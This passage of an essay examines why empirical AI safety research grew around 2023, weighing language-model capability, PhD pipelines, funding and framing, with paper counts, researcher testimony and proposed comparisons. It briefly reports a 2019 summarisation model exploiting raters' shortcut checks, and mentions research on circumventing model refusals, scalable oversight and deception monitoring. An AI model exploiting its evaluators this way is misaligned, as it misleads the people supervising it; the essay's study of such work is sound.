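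The doubling of safety papers in 2023 is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. ICLR submissions closed two months before its release and ICML submissions closed eight weeks after, which is hardly enough time for a new project. Only NeurIPS, whose *Call For Papers* set a May deadline, left people several months. Unless most of the extra papers were at NeurIPS, the rise must have begun with earlier models. GPT-3 is the obvious candidate, since OpenAI had opened it to all developers in supported countries ten months before ICLR's deadline.

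One weakness of this explanation is that it fits too many possible dates. An important model came out or became easier to use in every year from 2019 to 2023, so a jump in safety papers in any year from 2020 to 2025 would have followed one by a year or two. If the jump had come in 2021, for example, people would have credited GPT-2. A convincing version needs a reason why GPT-2 and GPT-3 had so little effect on the number of papers and later models had so much.

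Part of the answer may be that ChatGPT was an assistant, whereas GPT-2 continued the text it received. A model that tries to follow instructions and refuses some requests gives researchers more to test, because they can look for ways around the refusals and measure how often each one works. ChatGPT also brought such a model to the general public, so its failures mattered to far more people.

Overall research on generative AI, which produces text, images or other material, was booming too. *Brainrot* (2026) counts about 900 papers on generative AI in 2022 and about 9,000 in 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the main language-processing conferences. If safety papers at the first three conferences had also grown tenfold, they would have risen from 48 to about 480. They rose to 744, so the general boom could account for roughly three-fifths of the increase. The rest must have come from safety becoming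 more popular relative to other work in the field.

*Brainrot* defines safety much more broadly, and under that definition the effect nearly disappears. The papers it counts as safety papers rose from about 600 to just over 2,000, but only from 9 to 12 per cent of all papers at those conferences. In the three-conference count, the share of ethics papers also held steady. This is probably because researchers could already study biased or unreliable classifiers in 2019. Language models made the most difference to research on problems that earlier systems could not show.

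### What could researchers test without a language model?

The small game worlds of 2017 were good for testing whether a learning system causes damage on the way to its goal, because the designer of such a game knows everything that can happen in it. Researchers could not use them to test whether a system tells the truth, flatters the person questioning it, or gives advice that its user cannot check, because those tests require a system that can hold a conversation.

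Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI made this point in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), when they moved from simulated robots to text. They wrote that people had so far applied this kind of learning to deep networks only in fairly simple simulated environments, whereas complicated human goals probably need words. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (weights). People picked the best of four possible continuations of a passage, and their choices trained the model in the same way as in the backflip experiment. After 5,000 choices, the model could write in a more cheerful or more vivid style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86 per cent of the time.

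Summaries went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article, yet raters preferred these summaries even to ones that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and that the model had learned to exploit this. Nobody could have studied this problem with a simulated robot, because it depended on how people judge writing.

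The same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* criticized safety research for often being limited to simple tasks in video games, robotics or gridworlds. One method it proposed testing was debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that a judge who could not answer the question alone can still tell which side has the better argument. But no available system could argue well enough. In a short version of the proposal with the same title, OpenAI warned that current machine learning "may be too weak to uncover the issue" and suggested that people play the debaters until machines could.

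These researchers already thought experiments were worthwhile and had designed one, but they lacked a machine that could take part in it. Another hundred graduates in AI safety would not have supplied that machine.

By late 2022 the machines were good enough for a related experiment. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, studied how people might supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. Researchers had proposed several methods since 2018 but done relatively little empirical work on them. Ajeya Cotra had suggested a way to start in 2021, which she called sandwiching. It works like this:

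1. Choose a task at which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts.
2. Ask ordinary people to get reliable answers out of the model, without help from experts.
3. Have the experts check the answers afterwards.

The ordinary people in the experiment are in the position everyone would be in when dealing with a system more capable than any human, except that in the experiment someone can find out whether they were fooled.

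Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried a simplified version in which existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants answered exam questions from specialised subjects and had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story. They could chat with Anthropic's assistant, which was often wrong. With its help, they scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

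The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions for each. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group, who had scored far higher than the others without help and had beaten the model's best result. The design only works with people who know less than the model, and in 2022 two of the ten participants did not qualify. With the much weaker GPT-2, very few people would probably have qualified.

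Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 backflip paper, the 2019 GPT-2 paper and this one. Since at least some of the researchers were there throughout, a lack of trained people cannot explain why the third experiment came five years after the first. These researchers took on harder versions of the same problem as the models improved.

### Did outsiders have to wait for access?

Amodei and colleagues worked at companies that built their own models, but most researchers did not, and they could run only the experiments that the companies' releases allowed. Through an API, they could send text and study the replies. With a model's weights, they could also read the network's internal activity, deliberately retrain it to behave badly, or calculate which change to a question would best defeat its safeguards.

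Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argues that few people had full access to large language models because of the resources needed to train and run them, and that this had hindered work on robustness, bias, toxicity and misinformation. Meta offered LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to academics and other researchers who applied. It had an obvious interest in presenting its own release as the remedy, but the complaint is plausible. Training even the smallest of these models would have been expensive for a university group, and access to the weights let researchers study the models without training their own.

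The dates support the access argument only in part. LLaMA appeared twelve weeks before the NeurIPS 2023 deadline and seven months before the ICLR 2024 deadline, so papers that used its weights would mostly have appeared in 2024, when the number of safety papers nearly quadrupled. But researchers had already been able to download the largest GPT-2 for years, and OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that tens of thousands of developers were building on its service that March. So anyone determined to run safety experiments on a language model in 2021 could have found one.

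The available models were not very interesting to attack or supervise, though. GPT-2 had open weights but limited abilities, and the more capable GPT-3 could be used only through the API. Researchers who wanted the weights of a fairly capable model had much better options from 2023 on. The public code for the GPT-2 experiment shows how far behind outsiders had been, since it worked only with a model about a sixth the size of the one Ziegler and colleagues had used.

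Lack of access to the most advanced models still bothers academics. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, told Transformer that many researchers think they have to join a company to work on these models, and that work without them can feel less relevant. Yet the leading companies have written only a small share of the safety papers at the main conferences, so having the best model seems to matter less than having one good enough to show the problem.

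### How Krueger remembers the change

Krueger also wrote the memoir that dates the surge of interest in alignment to 2020. He published it in 2026, and it gives the most detailed account of how the mood changed among machine-learning researchers.

Krueger had expected scientists to take up alignment out of curiosity, because its problems are unusually deep and unsolved, but few did. By 2016 the field had gained some legitimacy, with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a first workshop at a major conference, and people at conferences no longer mocked it openly. They listened politely to Krueger's worries about AI destroying humanity and then changed the subject. More practical research, based on current machine learning, gained ground slowly for a few years.

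Progress in language models surged in 2020, shortly before Krueger became a professor. GPT-3 clearly had many useful abilities, but drawing them out took special skill. Making a model do what its users wanted suddenly became a practical problem with commercial value. According to Krueger, the whole field accepted alignment as a core technical problem within a few years, although most of the newcomers did not see misalignment as a threat to human survival.

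The professors were slower than their students to take an interest in alignment. Krueger remembers a phase when students wanted to work on it and their supervisors told them it was a waste of time. He had this conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning.

Starting in 2021, and increasingly in 2022, researchers who had been in the field at least as long as Krueger began to worry because the models worked so well, and some asked him what to do about the danger of extinction. They were still a minority, and many spoke cautiously because the subject remained somewhat taboo. Krueger was pleased by the attention, though uneasy about the research, because the popular methods made models more useful but, he thought, did little to make them trustworthy.

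This is one participant's memory, written some years later, after events had largely vindicated him. As a new professor known for working on alignment, Krueger would also have met more students who wanted to work on it than most professors would.

The number of conference papers did not surge until 2023. Interest can grow well before the number of papers does, and some early work went to preprints and workshops, so Krueger may be right about the conversations. His dates for the growing worry, 2021 and 2022, fit the 2023 surge better. They also come before ChatGPT, which is further evidence that GPT-3 and similar models had already begun to change researchers' minds.

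The first half of the account supports the capability-trend explanation about as directly as testimony can. The second half supports the supervisory version of the pipeline explanation. If willing students were asking for supervisors and being turned away, the field was losing research for lack of professors just when models had made that research possible.

### What other participants say

Naomi Saphra, the Harvard researcher, also told Transformer that universities were not short of students and that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, had risen about twentyfold in three years. There was a need for people to supervise students and receive funders' grants. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for advisers had pushed some academics in language processing to take up mechanistic interpretability.

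Established researchers met the demand for professors by moving over from a neighbouring subject, so nobody had to wait for a new generation to finish their doctorates. A pipeline explanation would have predicted that wait.

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the Alignment Research Center, gives some reason to doubt the commercial part of the explanation. He recalled being fairly well protected from commercial pressure and having room for research with no obvious use in a product, though he suspected that this had since become harder. Transformer reports that from about 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. Commercial value may therefore have increased the amount of safety work inside companies while reducing the share that others could read. Commercial value cannot have driven the rise in conference papers mainly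 through the leading companies, because they contributed to few of those papers. It may have contributed indirectly, by making a background in alignment useful to students who wanted jobs in industry.

### Why were there experiments in 2017 at all?

The best-known safety experiments of 2017 came before large language models, which is evidence that researchers did not have to wait for GPT-3. The backflip experiment was worth doing, because companies later used its method to train their assistants.

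Someone who favours the capability-trend explanation can reply that a few pioneers are not enough to form a field. The method had existed since 2017 and the papers explaining it were public, but hardly anyone took it up until it could make a chatbot behave well. This reply is reasonable for 2017 to 2022. It suggests that most researchers take up a problem when they can see it in a system they care about, and that a demonstration in a toy environment persuades only people who were already worried.

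The reply is weaker for the years before 2017. Robustness research grew within a few years of the first successful image-recognition networks, as the capability-trend explanation predicts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh likewise assume that the development and deployment of deep learning partly caused the growth they found from 2016, though they did not test this. But the progress of deep learning systems cannot explain why people who worried about much more advanced AI ran so few experiments on them; MIRI's preference for theory explains that better.

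### Who was able to respond?

A new model can make a problem urgent without increasing the number of people able to work on it. The rise in papers after 2022 shows that many people were able to respond, but they might have responded faster or better with more supervisors who knew the subject.

Krueger's dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a student became interested when GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, found a willing supervisor straight away, and published a first paper one to three years later. That paper would have appeared between mid-2021 and mid-2023. But the number of safety papers increased only slightly before 2023. If many students really were interested in 2020, most of their papers came late in that range or after it, and reluctant professors could have delayed them by a year or two.

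Other causes could have produced the same gap. There may have been few interested students in 2020 and many only after ChatGPT, or the students may have lacked a suitable model to work on. A student whose professor refused could also have joined a company, as several people who wrote the early papers did, or chosen an acceptable topic close to alignment. A year or two is therefore closer to an upper bound on the delay caused by missing supervisors after 2020 than to a best estimate. For earlier years, when few students were asking to work on alignment, Krueger's account gives no way to estimate the delay.

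## Can the explanations be told apart if they acted together?

Yearly totals alone can't show how much each cause contributed to the growth of AI safety research, because new PhDs, more money and better language models all arrived between 2020 and 2024. Comparing people, universities, countries or topics would reveal more. Much of the data already exists, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for doctoral programmes in AI safety.

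### Two histories with the same totals

In a hypothetical field, the number of papers depends only on how many researchers have trained in safety and how useful language models are for safety experiments, scored on an invented scale. In a history driven mostly by training, each trained researcher writes three papers a year and each point on the scale adds ten papers by outsiders. In a history driven mostly by models, each trained researcher writes one paper a year and each point adds 30.

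| Year | Trained researchers | Usefulness of models | Papers if mostly training | Papers if mostly models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | 1 | 30 + 10 = 40 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| 2022 | 20 | 2 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 20 + 60 = 80 |
| 2023 | 30 | 3 | 90 + 30 = 120 | 30 + 90 = 120 |
| 2024 | 40 | 4 | 120 + 40 = 160 | 40 + 120 = 160 |

The two histories have the same total every year. But if nobody had trained in safety, one would have had 40 papers in 2024 and the other 120. More years of data would not help tell them apart as long as both causes kept rising in step.

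Training, money and models did not increase exactly in step. The known programmes were too small for their students to have written most of the 2024 papers, though those students could still have influenced the people who did. Estimating the separate effects of the three causes from yearly totals would involve seven unknowns, an effect and a lag for each cause plus a starting level. The count of papers at the three main conferences provides only eight yearly totals, and the last is incomplete.

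The explanations would be easier to tell apart if one cause had changed while the others stayed constant, and funding came close to this in 2017. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy's funding for technical safety rose from $6.56 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, before GPT-2 existed and before the new programmes could have produced many graduates. The conferences still accepted only nine safety papers in 2019. This is weaker evidence against the funding explanation than it seems, because $30 million of the 2017 money was a single grant for the general support of OpenAI, which then had very few safety researchers.

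The other candidate is the collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT came out. The growth that followed could mean that the lost money hardly mattered, or that it mattered but ChatGPT's effect was larger.

### When more training changes nothing

Adding up separate contributions may be the wrong approach anyway. A safety experiment needs someone who is able to run it and wants to. Suppose the number of papers each year equals the number of researchers able to do the work or the number who want to, whichever is smaller. Increasing the larger number would then add no papers.

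In another invented example, a programme has trained 30 extra people by year 1. It teaches them skills but does not change how many people are interested in safety. By year 3, each of them is experienced enough to supervise five newcomers who could not have done the work without a supervisor.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to do the work | 20 | 100 | 600 |
| Able to, without the programme | 100 | 120 | 150 |
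| Papers without the programme | 20 | 100 | 150 |
| Able to, with the programme | 130 | 150 | 330 |
| Papers with the programme | 20 | 100 | 330 |
| Papers the programme adds | 0 | 0 | 180 |

For two years the programme looks like a waste of money, because lack of interest is what limits the number of papers. Then interest jumps, and the programme more than doubles the number of papers. A chart would show output rising from 100 to 330 in the year interest rose, and most people would credit interest alone.

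There is no correct way to divide the credit for year 3's papers between interest and the programme. There would have been 230 fewer papers if interest had stayed at 100, and 180 fewer without the programme. Those losses add up to 410, more than the total published that year, because most of the papers depended on both the rise in interest and the programme.

The example also assumes that the able and willing groups overlap as much as possible. In 2015 they were mostly separate, since MIRI's staff had the interest and machine-learning researchers had the skills. If 100 people are able and 20 are willing, but only five are both, the field gets five papers. It can get 20 by teaching the other 15 willing people or by persuading 15 more of the able ones. So a PhD programme could have helped even when skilled researchers were plentiful, though persuasion would probably have been quicker.

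By 2025 the field looked more like year 3. Late that year MATS Research, which runs the MATS mentoring programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented junior people and too few senior researchers to supervise them, even where there was money to hire. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. The interviewees gave impressions rather than counts, and some larger organisations had room for more staff but could not hire because of internal limits on headcount. Still, the supervisory version of the pipeline explanation predicts a shortage of supervisors after a sudden rise in interest. This does not show that supervisors were the main shortage in 2016, when hardly anyone was seeking supervision.

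### What if safety PhDs had started in 2010?

If the missing pipeline delayed empirical AI safety, an earlier pipeline should have brought it forward. If ten students a year had started PhDs in AI safety from autumn 2010, the first ten would have finished in mid-2016 at the median pace, just before CHAI opened.

Students would have found almost no field to join. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists nine events from 2005 to 2013, and every one before 2013 is the founding of an organisation, not a paper or grant. The list is one person's selection and surely incomplete, but a student looking for a research problem in 2010 would have had little to read.

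Under the pipeline explanation, the students would first have learned the methods of the time, such as hand-designed features for recognising images. AlexNet's victory came around the start of their third year, and they would have switched to neural networks along with everyone else. They might have been studying altered images or small game worlds by about 2014, three years before *AI Safety Gridworlds*. At the 10 to 20 per cent rate common in engineering, three to six of the 30 students who entered between 2010 and 2012 would have become professors who could supervise others, probably by 2020. CHAI's early successes supplied three professors by 2021. A much earlier start would therefore have helped the field modestly, by giving it a handful of extra professors when GPT-3 appeared.

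The framing explanation is less encouraging about what a PhD programme in 2010 would have achieved. The people most interested in the problem then were philosophers and others who reasoned about idealised agents, and they would have shaped what the students worked on. The theses might have been on decision theory, with no trained systems. Students can keep such habits for a long time. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness) studied physicians who had trained in research at the US National Institutes of Health. This training "durably imprinted" the direction of their work, and they went on to mentor more successful researchers than comparable physicians did. If safety students had been similar, a 2010 programme could have produced a generation of theorists who were still steering students away from experiments in 2020. Jan Leike's move from theory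 to experiments within months suggests that this was not inevitable.

If the funding explanation is right, the field would have struggled to pay PhD students once they graduated. AI Impacts put the cost of a researcher at a company at $300,000 a year, including computing power. At that rate, employing the ten graduates of 2016 would have cost $3 million a year. The whole field spent $6.6 million in 2016, and another ten students would have graduated the next summer. Most graduates would presumably have taken ordinary machine-learning jobs, though they could have returned when there was more money.

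Under the capability-trend explanation, the available systems would have limited what the students could study. They could have run experiments in simple simulations, but not on problems that appear only in language models. They would have been most useful after 2020, because they would have spent years thinking about AI safety before suitable models existed.

The pipeline and capability-trend explanations therefore both imply that early training could have helped a great deal in the 2020s, but they differ on the years before 2017. The success of the backflip experiment supports the pipeline explanation for those years, because a well-supervised student might have done something similar a year or two sooner. But few experiments of that period proved so useful, and more students would not necessarily have found more of them.

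### Four comparisons

ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone in machine learning at about the same time. If one group of researchers then moved into safety much faster than a similar group, ChatGPT alone cannot explain the difference. The table lists four ways to use this idea.

| Comparison | Would favour the pipeline explanation | Would favour another explanation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
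| Fellowship winners and applicants who narrowly missed | winners take up safety much more often | both take it up equally often, mostly after 2022 (capability trend) | careers and papers are public, rankings are not |
| Universities with early safety groups and similar ones without | those with groups respond faster to new models | all respond alike (capability trend), or growth follows local grants (funding) | public, but thin before 2021 |
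| Countries with and without programmes | growth comes later or stays smaller without them | growth comes everywhere at once (capability trend) | partial |
| Topics that need large language models and topics that do not | both grow as students graduate | only the first kind jumps (capability trend), or growth follows grants for each topic (funding) | public |

### Fellows and the applicants who nearly won

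The best model for studying fellows is *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021), which compared 1,836 winners of the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship with 1,842 students who received an honourable mention but no money. The study matched the two groups on characteristics such as field and gender, and followed them for ten years after the award. Winning raised the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points. The two groups' numbers of papers diverged three years after the award, but winning did not increase the number among the most productive tenth of students. It also had no significant effect on getting a tenure-track job.

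If the Open Phil AI Fellowship had the same effect on finishing, its 41 fellows would include about one person who would not otherwise have got a PhD. A comparison that small could not detect such an effect, but it might detect a change in career direction, which matters more here and could be much larger. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories* compares fellows with finalists among more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes. Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job in the year after the fellowship, and some of the difference lasted for up to eight years.

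Rejection can also affect applicants who narrowly miss an award. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) examined applicants for grants from the National Institutes of Health. Among those who stayed active in research, a narrow miss raised the probability of publishing a highly cited paper over the next ten years by 6.1 per cent. If the same were true in AI safety, a useful fellowship could look harmful when its fellows were compared only with rejected applicants who stayed in research. A study would therefore have to follow all applicants, including those who left.

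Nobody appears to have done this for PhD fellowships in AI safety or for shorter programmes. Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* checked 17 programmes, most lasting less than six months. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, although all of them score applicants and turn most away. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* gathered data on more than 600 former fellows but did not establish how many would have entered the field anyway.

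The programmes do have surveys. In one by MATS, 78 per cent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Fewer than half of the alumni responded, according to Thomas-Walters, and 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field another way.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, and checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The method works only if selectors can't rank people precisely near the cutoff. One senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues give some support to this assumption, since they often changed by more than a point out of ten as the researcher got to know their work. One of the two who did best was first rated "below average". Most programmes are too small to study alone,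 so they would have to pool their data.

Even a perfect study of the Open Phil fellowship would test only part of the pipeline explanation. Nearly all the fellows had already started a PhD, and many of the applicants who narrowly missed probably had too, so the study would show what the money and the community added to a doctorate. Measuring what a doctorate in AI safety adds would require comparing students CHAI admitted with those it nearly admitted. Following the fellowship applicants also would not reveal whether someone equally good would have filled a fellow's later job if the fellow had not. If so, the fellowship changed who did the work without enlarging the field.

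### Universities with and without early groups

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives founding dates for university groups, including 2016 for CHAI at Berkeley, 2018 for Stanford's safety centre and 2021 for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT. The dates need checking before use, because the list also puts David Krueger's group in 2016, several years before he became a professor.

The data and code for *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the source of the three-conference count, are public, so a researcher could add each author's university and compare MIT with a similar university that had no group. But the data start in 2019, too late to show Berkeley before its centre opened. They cover two years before MIT had a group, but the conferences accepted only 35 safety papers from all institutions in those years, far too few to check whether MIT was already ahead. It might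 have been, because a department that hires a safety researcher is probably already interested in the subject.

In ETO's broader count, researchers at Carnegie Mellon contributed to 646 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, compared with 452 at MIT, 445 at Stanford and 412 at Berkeley. Berkeley had the largest early programme but came last of these four. This is weak evidence against a strong local effect, because the figures are not adjusted for the size of each university's AI research and include a lot of work outside CHAI's aims. A local comparison would also miss students who leave, such as the CHAI graduates who became professors elsewhere.

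### China as a test case

The main programmes of 2015–2018 were not in China, yet Chinese researchers responded quickly to the new models. According to *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024), their papers on the safety of the most advanced models rose from an average of six a month between about April and October 2023 to nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. Eleven research groups, most of them at universities, wrote a substantial share of the papers. In eight of the groups, at least one leading safety researcher had received a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference or was among the most cited 2 per cent in their field. These were established researchers taking up a new subject, as the capability-trend explanation would lead us to expect.

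Other details fit the pipeline explanation better. Chinese authors are less common in safety research than in AI research generally, according to ETO, so the countries that started earlier may have kept an advantage. *The State of AI Safety in China* also found little research on interpretability, the largest safety topic at the three main conferences. Interpretability may have spread more slowly to places without experienced mentors. But that report's count leaves out studies of smaller models, which are common in interpretability, and ETO's leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Chinese researchers could also read everything that Western programmes had published, so their speed does not show how fast the field would have grown without those programmes.

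### Topics with and without large models

The data on topics are the easiest to use, and so far they favour the capability-trend explanation. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that tests for dangerous capabilities, research on deception and ways of monitoring models grew from almost nothing. All three depend heavily on capable language models. Foundational work on agents, which needs no model, barely grew. If new graduates had driven the growth, some would presumably have chosen topics that need no model.

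The contrast is harder to interpret than it looks because foundational work had gone out of fashion too. The classifier behind the three-conference count also defines safety partly as research on advanced models, so it may leave out experiments on simpler ones. A fairer test would take experimental topics that were still popular and that researchers could study with either kind of model, such as unwanted side effects or flaws in reward functions. It would then mark which papers needed a model more capable than GPT-2.

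Grants for individual topics are one way to test the funding explanation. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces only about $1 million in grants specifically to interpretability, and calculates that the topic's share of research attention is about 37 times what would be expected from that amount. Funders evidently did not decide which topics grew by funding each one directly. They may still have paid for much of this work through general grants to organisations, which the calculation does not assign to a topic.

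The most direct test of the supervisory version would compare research growth by both university and topic. It would check whether universities with early safety groups increased their research on language-model safety more in 2023 and 2024 than similar universities did, after adjusting for the size of their machine-learning departments. If they did, and their work on other topics grew no faster than elsewhere, that would suggest that ChatGPT created the demand and that supervisors helped determine how much of it each university could meet.
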